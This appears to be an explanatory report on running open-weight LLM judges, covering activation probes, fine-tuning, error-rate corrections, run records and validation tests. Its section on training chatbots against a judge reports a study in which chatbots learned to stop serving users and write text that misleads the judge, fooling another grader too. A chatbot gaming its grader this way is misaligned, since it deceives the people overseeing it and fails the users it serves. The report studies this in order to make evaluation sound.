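
### Signals inside the judge

While a model reads a prompt, each layer computes several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. A proprietary model's activations stay on the provider's server. With an open model, researchers can save them and, without changing the judge, train a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts human labels from the activations.

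Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained probes for 50 open judges on eight sets of paired answers. The table compares the probes with the judges' own verdicts, averaged over both orders of the answers. It also shows how often a rule based only on answer length would match the human labels.

| Test set | Length alone | Judges' verdicts | Probes | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
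| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% | +22.3 |
| LLMBar (adversarial) | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% | +39.0 |
| RewardBench (easy) | 77% | 81.5% | 87.9% | +6.4 |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% | +5.9 |
| Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% | +1.5 |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% | +0.3 |
| PKU-Safe | 51% | 60.8% | 64.7% | +3.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% | −2.7 |

The large gains come from the sets where length predicts the label, so the probes may have learned partly to measure length. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, accuracy on LLMBar fell from 84.6 to 68.6 percent. That is still far above the 50.7 percent that probes reached with shuffled labels, so the judges' activations contained information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect.

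On JudgeBench, where the judge has to know which answer is correct, the probes added almost nothing. A probe probably cannot supply knowledge that the judge lacks, so it would not help an old judge that cannot follow a new chatbot's mathematics. Probes also gave no advantage on two tests in which judges scored single answers against a rubric.

In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that probes can improve rubric scoring. They had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 rate 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and measured agreement with experts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Probes agreed with the experts better than the judges' scores did in seven of the eight combinations of model and criterion, although both gains for relevance could be due to chance. For Gemma, agreement rose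 from 0.50 to 0.68 on coherence but fell from 0.64 to 0.56 on consistency.

The largest gain was in fluency, where Gemma's agreement rose from −0.42 to 0.56. But the rubric required text without formatting problems, and all the summaries were in lower case. The judge may have marked them down for this while the experts ignored it. If so, an API user could have fixed much of the problem by rewriting the prompt.

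Probes can also help an evaluator decide which verdicts people should check. In *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026), three open models solved mathematics problems and then judged their own solutions. When people could review only 5 percent of the solutions, choosing them with a probe caught more of the errors than choosing them by the probability the judge gave to "yes". The share of all errors caught rose by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points, with a median of 7.4.

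Suppose 200 of 1,000 solutions are wrong and people can review 50. If the judge's probabilities lead them to 30 errors, 170 of the 950 unreviewed solutions are still wrong, or 17.9 percent. A probe with the median gain would lead them to about 45 errors, which is a better use of their time but still leaves 155 of the 200 errors undetected, or 16.3 percent of the unreviewed solutions.

Every probe needs labelled examples of the material it will be used on. For all three models, Gulati and Wunder's probes ranked solutions less well when the solutions came from a different set of problems than the training data. The two sets also differed in number format and maximum answer length, so the change of problems may not explain all of the loss.

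### Seeing the numbers is not understanding them

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about quality, but it does not show whether the judge used that information to reach its verdict or what the individual activation values mean.

Haldar and colleagues examined Gemma's activations using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates activations into a longer list of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable idea. For each criterion, 42 to 87 features were associated with high or low expert ratings. But the descriptions of these features in Neuronpedia, a public library of explanations, mentioned numbers and computer code rather than anything like coherence or fluency.

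Changing the activations while a judge runs gives stronger evidence about causes. Mukherjee and Sitaram switched off a few attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, and reduced the judges' bias towards answers in one position by 33 to 54 percent. Switching off randomly chosen heads reduced it by about 3 percent. They also removed most of the bias towards longer answers, but this didn't make the judges agree with people more often.

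A common shortcut estimates the importance of each model component without switching it off. In one test, its estimates correlated at only 0.31 with the components' measured effects. An evaluator who relied on the shortcut to explain a disputed verdict could blame the wrong part of the model.

Inspection is therefore most useful for building and testing corrections. Someone contesting a verdict will usually learn more by changing a sentence in the answer and rerunning the judge, which also works through an API.

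### Fitting a judge to one rubric

To fine-tune a judge, an evaluator collects answers that people or a stronger model have labelled under the rubric. The software runs the judge on each answer and calculates a loss, −log P(correct label), which is small when the judge gave the correct label a high probability. The software then adjusts the judge's weights slightly to reduce the loss.

Adjusting billions of weights takes a lot of memory. A popular method called LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to some of the model's tables of weights:

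W_new = W + B × A

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training two small matrices, B and A, whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. B can be 4,096 by 16 and A 16 by 4,096, so together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 percent as many. An evaluator can therefore keep one base model and a small LoRA file for each rubric, but has to record the revision hash of both.

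In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on scores from the larger gpt-oss-120b. The 14-billion-parameter version's agreement with gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.42 to 0.88. Giving the same model a detailed rubric for each request, without fine-tuning, raised agreement to 0.61, so better instructions alone achieved part of the gain. These figures measure agreement with another model and do not show whether the judges agreed more with people.

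With few human labels, the results depend on the training method. Mukherjee and Sitaram retrained all the weights of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral judge on 3,349 labels, and its accuracy fell from 70.0 to 65.9 percent. Most of the loss was on safety comparisons, where accuracy fell from 71.6 to 56.9 percent. They had not tuned the settings for the full retraining, so better settings might have avoided the loss. A probe trained on the same labels reached 75.3 percent overall. In a separate comparison, LoRA raised average accuracy from 55.0 to 72.4 percent, while probes reached 63.4 percent.

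An evaluator who fine-tunes a judge should test it on old material as well as on the new rubric. One of Together AI's two judges did slightly worse after training.

Companies that sell proprietary models offer less and less fine-tuning. In May 2026, OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new customers, and in July it did the same for customers who had not recently used a fine-tuned model. Google Cloud still lets customers fine-tune some Gemini models on labelled examples, including for classification, but Google keeps the weights.

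Weights from an untrusted source may have been tampered with, so evaluators should download them from the developer and check the revision hash.

### Training a chatbot to please the judge

A developer who knows which judge will grade a chatbot can practise against it. The simplest way is to score several versions with the judge and submit the one with the lowest measured harmful rate. Suppose a developer has 20 versions, all with a true harmful rate of 3 percent, and the judge's errors make the measured rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The lowest of the 20 measured rates will average about 2.1 percent, so the developer will appear to have made progress.

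Training a chatbot against a judge rewards it for whatever raises the score, even when the judge is mistaken. Developers do this because many tasks have no answer key. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model trained this way. Its developers chose not to keep the version that the judge scored highest, to limit how far the model drifted.

Liu and colleagues studied the danger directly in March 2026. They treated gpt-oss-120b as a "gold standard" and used its scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges. They then used each small judge's scores as rewards to train three small chatbots. Finally, gpt-oss-120b graded the chatbots.

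Nearly all the chatbots scored close to the maximum from the judge used to train them. The table shows how well each judge matched gpt-oss-120b beforehand and how gpt-oss-120b scored the resulting chatbots.

| Judge used for training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's final scores for the chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with detailed rubrics | 0.90 | Low |
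| 8B, reasoning, not trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 0.86 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 0.86 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 0.89 | High |

Agreement on ordinary answers did not predict which judges the chatbots could exploit. Chatbots trained with the judge that had the highest agreement in the table received low scores from gpt-oss-120b.

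When the researchers read the high-scoring answers of a Llama 3.1 8B chatbot trained by the 4B reasoning judge, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked and was writing text that misled the judge. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times did not prevent this. The same chatbot did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, scoring 89.6 percent in creative writing against 85.2 percent for Gemini 2.5. Chatbots trained from two Qwen models did much worse there, so the trick does not always work on another judge.

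In the experiment, a chatbot that had learned to fool an open judge also fooled GPT-4.1, a proprietary model that played no part in the training. Keeping a judge's weights secret therefore does not fully protect an evaluator. But the successful small judges needed gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, which anyone can read because the model is open-weight. Companies often hide or summarise the reasoning of their proprietary models, which would make this kind of imitation harder.

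Developers can also practice against a proprietary judge if a benchmark names it and publishes the prompt. They can send it as many answers as their budget allows. Each of Liu and colleagues' longest training runs needed more than a million verdicts. An API's owner would see and charge for that many requests, and could block them, while nobody outside the developer's company would notice the same practice on a downloaded judge.

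### A private judge made from public parts

An evaluation body can download an open model, fine-tune it as a judge on its own labels and keep the resulting weights private. It then has full control over the judge, and developers cannot practise on the exact model that will grade them.

MLCommons offers its AILuminate grader only through an online service and keeps some of the test prompts hidden. When the benchmark launched, AIwire (2024) reported that none of the tested chatbots had been given access to the grader. Developers can, however, practise offline as often as they like with public tools such as Llama Guard.

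Keeping a judge private protects it only partly, because its components are public. A chatbot trained to score well with Llama Guard might also score well with a private judge built from similar models, much as the one trained against a Qwen3 judge scored well with GPT-4.1. Published results also leak information. A developer who may submit 20 versions can select the best-scoring one without seeing the judge, so the evaluation body also has to limit submissions.

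Keeping the judge secret also loses one of the main benefits of open judges, that outsiders can rerun the test and dispute individual labels. One compromise is to publish the private judge's revision hash when testing begins and release the weights once the judge is no longer in use. Anyone could then check the released files against the hash and verify the old grades. Developers would still learn something about the next judge if it resembled the old one.

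### What the licences allow

Even when an evaluator holds the weights, the licence can restrict what users build with them and set conditions for publishing a fine-tuned copy (Vercel, *Open weight models for teams routing production traffic off frontier APIs*).

gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3 are released under Apache 2.0, the least restrictive of the common licences. It permits commercial use and modification for any purpose. Anyone who distributes a modified copy must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. An evaluator who keeps a fine-tuned judge private has almost no obligations under the licence.

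Meta's licence for Llama 4 has more conditions. Users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy, and if they break the agreement, Meta can end it and require them to delete the model. Anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs must give it a name that begins with "Llama", which would include a small judge trained on Llama Guard's verdicts. The policy also withholds the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models from people and companies based in the European Union. This appears to cover Llama Guard 4, which reads images as well as text, so an evaluator based there should get legal advice before building a benchmark on it.

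Google's terms for Gemma 2, which also cover the original ShieldGemma, prohibit certain uses and require anyone who shares the model to impose the same limits on recipients. Offering the model as a hosted service counts as sharing it. Google also reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use it reasonably believes breaks the terms. Google has no obvious way to switch off a copy on an evaluator's own computer, but the evaluator could lose the right to run it.

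Developers sometimes change licences between versions of a model. An evaluator should store the licence text alongside the weights, because a later version's terms may not apply to the older files.

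## When a weaker fixed grader is the better choice, and how to run one

Even when a judge model's licence permits the use, an evaluator still has to decide whether control over the model justifies its extra mistakes. If the evaluator knows how often a grader errs in each direction, a simple formula can correct the reported rate for those errors. A mediocre grader with known error rates can then give a more accurate figure than an excellent one whose error rates have changed unnoticed.

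### Correcting the rate

A grader's flags are a mixture of harmful answers it caught and safe answers it wrongly flagged:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction's denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags harmful and safe answers equally often.

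Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are harmful. A frontier grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 95 of the harmful answers and 18 of the safe ones. A fixed open judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 80 of the harmful answers and 90 of the safe ones.

| Grader | Actual sensitivity | Actual specificity | Observed rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
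| Frontier grader, as validated | 0.95 | 0.98 | 11.3% | 10.0% |
| Frontier grader, after an unnoticed change | 0.95 | 0.93 | 15.8% | 14.8% |
| Fixed open judge | 0.80 | 0.90 | 17.0% | 10.0% |

In the middle row, the company has updated its model but the evaluator still corrects with the old specificity of 0.98, so the reported rate is almost 50% higher than the true one. The open judge makes many more mistakes, but the evaluator has measured them.

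Dividing by J also magnifies chance variation. With an observed rate p on n answers, and error rates that the evaluator knows exactly,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) / J

This gives 1.7 percentage points for the open judge and 1.1 for the frontier grader. Counting both chance variation and bias, the open judge has the smaller expected error once the frontier grader's specificity has fallen by a little over one point, or about a dozen extra false alarms among the 900 safe answers.

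*Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies the same algebra to a limit instead of a result. If a company may release a chatbot only when under 5 percent of its answers are harmful, the matching limit on the share of answers the open judge flags is 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 13.5 percent.

### When the error rates are estimates

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the error rates from answers that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include that uncertainty:

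variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Here θ is the corrected rate, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled safe and harmful answers. Suppose people label a separate random sample of 300 answers and find 270 safe and 30 harmful.

| Method | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Frontier grader, error rates known exactly | 1.1 |
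| Frontier grader, error rates from 300 labels | 1.4 |
| Open judge, error rates known exactly | 1.7 |
| Open judge, error rates from 300 labels | 3.1 |
| The 300 labels alone, with no grader | 1.7 |

In the case shown in the last row, an evaluator would get a more precise figure by reporting the share of harmful answers among the 300 labelled answers than by using those labels to correct the open judge.

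Lee and colleagues calculate that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before the corrected rate can be more precise than the labels alone, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers. Near 0.85, the corrected rate can be more precise only when the true rate is close to 50 percent. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two answers, met the condition, but GPT-4.1 mini met it on a different benchmark.

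A weak judge is therefore worth calibrating mainly if the evaluator can reuse the labels. Labelling 300 answers from each of ten chatbots takes 3,000 labels, whereas calibrating the judge once for all ten takes 300. Reuse also helps when comparing the chatbots, because an error in the estimated specificity moves all ten corrected rates by nearly the same amount.

### Corrections that fail on another model

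Reuse assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on every chatbot, which fixed weights do not guarantee. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the bias when the rates differ:

bias = [θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)] / J

If specificity is 5 points lower on one chatbot's answers, the corrected rate is 4.8 points too high with the frontier grader, as in the example, and 6.4 points too high with the open judge. The open judge's error is larger because its J is smaller.

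In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a case where the correction made a wrong estimate worse. Two judges marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to MMLU-Pro questions. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points. The shared correction used one set of error rates for both models, while the last column is based on labelled answers from each model.

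| Subject and judge | True difference | Uncorrected | Shared correction | Labels from each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

Gemma was better at biology, but the shared correction put it far behind Qwen, and the 95 percent confidence intervals (−49.3 to −19.4 for Mistral Large) excluded zero. The judges were much worse at marking Gemma's biology answers than Qwen's, with Mistral Large's J at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. A J of 0.09 is too low to rely on, so biology is an extreme case. Mathematics is more worrying. J was between 0.40 and 0.67 there, and the difference in J between the two models could have been due to chance, but the shared correction still produced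 a clear gap between two models that were almost equal.

Fiedler recommends that evaluators publish J for each model and the difference in J between models, with confidence intervals for both. Fiedler also recommends making weaker claims when J is low or the difference is large. Checking the difference requires labels for every model, so reuse saves much less work than it otherwise would.

The method in the last column, called PPI++, starts from the labels and uses the judge only to refine them:

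estimate = labelled rate + λ × (judge's rate on the test − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

Suppose people label 11 percent of a sample harmful, and the judge flags 19 percent of that sample but only 17 percent of the whole test. The sample probably contained slightly too many harmful answers. With λ at 0.35, the estimate falls from 11 to 10.3 percent. The method chooses λ to minimise the variance, so if the judge is useless, λ is near zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. With the 300 labels in the earlier example, the open judge would reduce the standard error slightly, from 1.7 to about 1.5 points.

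Error rates can also change with the kind of answer. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of transcripts from web-browsing agents in which three judges recognised 84 to 88 percent of the successes in the shortest third of transcripts, but only 18 to 48 percent in the longest third. An agent that takes more steps would therefore look worse than it is. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a version of its method with separate error rates for different groups of answers, but this needs many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided transcripts into 48 groups by length, task and use of tools, and even 4,800 labels left a fifth of the material in groups with too few examples.

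The wording of a test can have the same effect. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about invented cities, films and scientists, then varied the follow-up prompt. The automatic scorer had an overall F1 of 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6 to 33.3 percent depending on the prompt. With 48 answers per prompt, some of that spread could be chance. On 300 matched cases, one prompt raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by 2.3 points according to the reference rater. The reference rater was also a language model, so the gap doesn't prove which estimate is right.

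### Sixteen labels from the new subject

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (September 2026), Afrin and Shihab tested whether a correction to a judge's stated probabilities carries over from one area to another. Thirteen judges gave the probability that an answer was correct in eight areas, including mathematics, summarising and programming. The researchers fitted a correction in one area and applied it in another, for 1,176 combinations.

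In the main set of 448, a two-parameter adjustment called Platt scaling made the probabilities worse than no adjustment 34 percent of the time without labelled answers from the new area and 12 percent of the time with them. Temperature scaling, which has one parameter, made the probabilities worse 13 percent of the time without such answers and 9 percent of the time when fitted to 16 of them. Much of the improvement from 34 to 9 percent therefore comes from the simpler method.

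The difference in accuracy between two areas was a poor predictor of the damage from Platt scaling. The correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. Most of the judges were small, and each test had only 24 answers, so the averages are more reliable than any single case.

Sixteen local labels take little effort to collect and are evidently useful for adjusting probabilities. But the rate correction needs specificity measured to within one or two percentage points, which requires far more labels.

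### Where a fixed judge pays off

The worked example assumes that the evaluator doesn't notice the frontier grader's drop in specificity. On an anchor set with 300 safe answers, a drop from 0.98 to 0.93 would raise the number of false alarms from about 6 to 21, which the evaluator would probably notice. A drop of one percentage point would add only three. A fixed judge is therefore most useful for avoiding small changes that the evaluator can't detect with an anchor set, and larger ones that the evaluator can detect but not undo.

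A weaker fixed judge suits an evaluator who compares similar chatbots over a long period on a fairly common kind of harm. An example is someone who tests each quarterly version of a customer-service chatbot for bad advice. The evaluator would still have people label some answers from each version, because judges can miss more of newer models' mistakes.

The weak judge is nearly useless for measuring rare harm. If 0.1 percent of answers are harmful, the open judge in the example flags 10.07 percent of all answers, and the corrected rate has a standard error of 1.4 points on 1,000 answers. Reducing that error to 0.05 points would take about 740,000 answers and a nearly exact estimate of the judge's specificity. The judge also isn't worth using for a single test of one chatbot, because the labels alone give a more precise estimate.

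An evaluator can also avoid relying on stable error rates by having people check a random sample of answers in every round and scaling up the corrections. Suppose the judge flags 170 of 1,000 answers, and a random check of 100 finds seven more false alarms than misses. That scales to 70 across all 1,000, so the estimate is 170 − 70, or 100 harmful answers. Ameur and colleagues tested a refined version on four simulated agents. It kept the largest bias below 0.3 percentage points, while the ordinary correction was wrong by up to 24.5 points and never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 attempts. An evaluator who can run such checks every round may as well use the most accurate grader available, even if its owner changes it between rounds.

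### A record of every run

An evaluator who chooses a fixed judge has to keep more than the weights fixed. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as the combination of its weights, chat template, rubric, decoding settings, serving software and parser (the code that extracts the verdict from the model's output), and treats a change to any of them as creating a new judge.

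| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Revision hash of the weights and any LoRA file | A model's name can refer to several versions |
| Tokenizer files | They determine how the software splits text into tokens |
| Chat template and rubric, in full | An extra start token or an automatic date can change verdicts |
| Engine, version and launch options | Defaults differ between engines |
| Precision and quantization file | Two 4-bit copies can contain different weights |
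| GPU type, number of GPUs and driver version | They affect the order of additions |
| Temperature, seed, length limit, penalties and reasoning effort | All of them can change the output |
| Parser code and threshold | They turn the output into the reported label |

Two of Usami and colleagues' tests show why the parser is on the list. In one, a copy of the open model Devstral Small 2 put 211 of its 612 verdicts inside code markup, which the parser did not accept. In the other, gpt-oss-20b chose the right answer 98 percent of the time with one prompt, but 33 of its 612 outputs were unreadable. The researchers had set a limit of 1 percent for unreadable outputs, so they rejected both runs. The first run might have met the limit with a more tolerant parser, but changing the parser would have made a different judge that needed its own tests.

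Details are easy to leave out of the record. Afrin and Shihab did not record the revision hashes of their main judges when they first scored the answers. A later run resolved the omission by reproducing the scores exactly, but this was possible only because the right files were still available. Saving each raw output with its record lets someone rerun the parser years later without running the judge.

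### Tests before use and after every change

The evaluator should set the tolerance for a change of engine, driver or GPU before seeing the results, and can derive it from the rate formula. With the open judge in the example, a one-point fall in specificity raises the corrected rate by 1.3 points. If the evaluator can accept an error of one point in that rate, specificity may fall by at most 0.8 points, or two extra false alarms on 300 safe anchors. The evaluator rescores the anchors immediately before and after the change, and goes back to the old setup if the difference exceeds the tolerance.

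The judge's ordinary variation has to be smaller than the tolerance, or every check will fail. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges changed their pairwise verdicts an average of 13.6 percent of the time when nothing else changed. The rate was over 20 percent for 28 percent of the questions. Evaluators who run a judge on their own server can remove most of this variation with a deterministic mode.

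The evaluator needs two anchor sets, a random sample to estimate sensitivity and specificity and a separate set of borderline answers to detect changes. Borderline answers are the best for detecting a change, but they give a misleading estimate of the error rates. For one of Crayton's prompts, 67 percent of the scorer's flags were right in a sample of hard cases, compared with 96 percent in a representative sample.

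A null test checks how a judge behaves when there is no difference to detect. Usami and colleagues gave judges two identical answers, for which the only correct verdict is a tie. They required at most 1 percent unreadable outputs, strong evidence that the judge prefers one of two identical answers less than 5 percent of the time, and strong evidence that it picks the better of two different answers at least 75 percent of the time.

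The last requirement is necessary because a judge that always declares a tie would pass the null test. With a neutral prompt, Qwen2.5 32B never preferred one answer in the 102 identical pairs, and it chose the better answer in 82 percent of the other pairs. With a stricter prompt, it still passed the null test but chose the better answer only 59 percent of the time, mostly because it declared many more ties. With the neutral prompt, gpt-oss-120b preferred one answer in 2 of the 102 identical pairs and failed the null test. Its true rate of such preferences could have been as high as 6 percent, so an evaluator who wants to allow a couple of failures needs more pairs.

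A judge with a good overall figure can also be weak in one area. On a larger set of 485 tasks, a Qwen3.5 judge passed both tests with the strict prompt but agreed with the reference labels on only 38 percent of comparisons about following precise instructions. An evaluator should set a minimum agreement rate for each category that matters. For a safety classifier, the simplest null test is a blank answer to a harmful question, which the classifier should label "safe".

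Norman and colleagues propose a *Minimum Viable Validation Protocol* that applies to any pairwise judge:

1. Report kappa, or a similar measure that corrects for chance, alongside raw agreement.
2. Grade each pair in both orders and report how far the share of wins for the first position is from half.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature zero, with saved responses switched off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one that tests preferences and one that tests correctness.
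5. If agreement between runs exceeds 0.95, check that the position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

Qwen 3 8B fails the last step, and so does Gemini 2.5 Flash, a proprietary model with a bias of 0.125. The protocol sets no minimum for kappa, so the evaluator has to choose one. Its second step also needs a count of the verdicts that change when the answers are swapped, because a judge that favours the first answer on half the pairs and the second on the other half has an average bias of zero, even though every verdict depends on the order.

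RAND's Judge Reliability Harness automates another group of tests, and anyone can use its code under the MIT licence. Dev and colleagues describe how it has a language model rewrite a few graded answers. The judge should change its verdict if a rewrite reverses the correct label, but not if it alters the spacing, wording or length while keeping the meaning. The tool can also edit an AI agent's logs so that the agent appears to break a rule or follow it.

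Dev and colleagues tested judges on three benchmarks by changing the layout, wording and length of the text. On two of them, judges were least reliable when spacing and indentation changed, and did better with paraphrases. Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick tended to be the most reliable judge tested, and it cost a fraction of what the proprietary ones did. But each test used only 10 or 16 items. A judge that passes all ten could still fail 26 percent of the time, so the ranking is weak evidence and an evaluator should run larger sets. People also need to review the rewritten items, since reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 agent logs in one set.

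### Cascades, panels and second opinions

Evaluators can also combine a fixed judge with other graders. Huang and colleagues had a small open judge grade every item, then had GPT-4 regrade the half on which the judge was least confident, which halved the API cost. They measured confidence by how spread out the judge's probabilities were at each token, then subtracted the same measure for the judge's base model. This calculation requires the full probabilities from both models, so it works only with open weights.

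The second grader helped mostly on material unlike the judge's training data. JudgeLM's accuracy rose from 82.8 to 96.4 percent on a safety benchmark, but only from 82.4 to 84.5 percent on its own test. An evaluator whose material closely resembles the training data would gain little from the second grader.

The saving is small unless the test is large. Suppose each grading prompt has 1,500 tokens. At the April 2026 prices that Norman and colleagues list, grading 1,000 answers with Claude Opus 4.6 costs $7.50 in input tokens. A cascade that starts with GPT-oss 120B and sends half the answers to Opus costs about $4. For a million answers, the figures are $7,500 and about $4,000. With a few thousand answers, paying people to label the anchors will cost far more than either option.

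An evaluator who uses a cascade also gives up some control, because the proprietary grader can change and so can the share of answers that reaches it. Crayton shows that the overall error is an average of the two graders' errors, weighted by how many answers each one grades. If a new chatbot writes in an unfamiliar style, the open judge may become less confident and pass on more answers, which changes the overall error even though neither grader has changed. The evaluator should record the share passed on for every chatbot and label a sample of the answers graded by each grader.

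A panel of open judges avoids using the proprietary model. *Designing Open-Weight Judge Panels for Text Evaluation*, a blog post about work in progress, recommends judges from different model families, none of them related to the models under test. Shared mistakes reduce the benefit of a majority vote. If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time when they err independently, but only 80 percent when they all make the same mistakes.

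Real judges fall somewhere between making independent errors and making identical ones. The analysis that Ameur and colleagues cite found that judges of web agents, including two built on the same model, often made the same errors. Voting can even make judging worse. If three independent judges each recognise only 40 percent of the successes in long transcripts, their majority recognises about 35 percent. Yang and colleagues include the correlation between judges' errors among their measures of reliability, and an evaluator can calculate it from the anchors before paying for a second and third judge.

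The third arrangement uses a frontier grader for the reported score and a fixed open judge as a check on it. In the worked example, the frontier grader's observed rate jumps from 11.3 to 15.8 percent, while the open judge's stays at 17.0. That divergence is a reason to rescore the anchors with both. It does not prove that the frontier grader changed, because a new chatbot might produce a kind of harm that only the better grader recognises. The open judge costs little to run on every answer, and for this purpose consistency matters more than accuracy.

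### Staff and hardware

The hardware required depends almost entirely on the size of the judge. The table counts only the memory for the weights, and the engine needs more for the prompts.

| Judge | Memory for the weights | Likely hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter classifier, 16-bit | 16 GB | One 24 GB desktop GPU |
| ShieldGemma 27B, 16-bit | 54 GB | One 80 GB data-centre GPU |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, 4-bit | About 60 GB | One 80 GB data-centre GPU |
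| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters, 8-bit | 671 GB | More than eight 80 GB GPUs |

Small judges need little machine time. Usami and colleagues ran a 4-bit judge with 35 billion parameters on their own hardware, and it completed all 2,910 verdicts within their three-hour limit. An evaluator who tests a chatbot monthly can rent a GPU for an afternoon. The largest open judges, which come closest to frontier accuracy, need a server that few small teams own, and keeping one running between tests would be wasteful.

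Staff time is harder to reduce. An engineer has to install the engine, compare its prompts with the developer's template, write the parser, run the acceptance tests, and rerun those tests after each update. Security patches can force an update at a bad time, so the engineer should keep a copy of the old software that runs offline. Someone who knows the subject has to label the anchors and a sample of answers from each new chatbot. At one answer a minute, 300 labels take five hours, or ten if two people label each answer, and technical subjects take much longer.

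A team without an engineer can hire one to set up the judge and write down the procedure, but it still needs somebody who can tell when an anchor check has failed. If nobody can do that, a proprietary grader with a random human check in each round is the safer choice.
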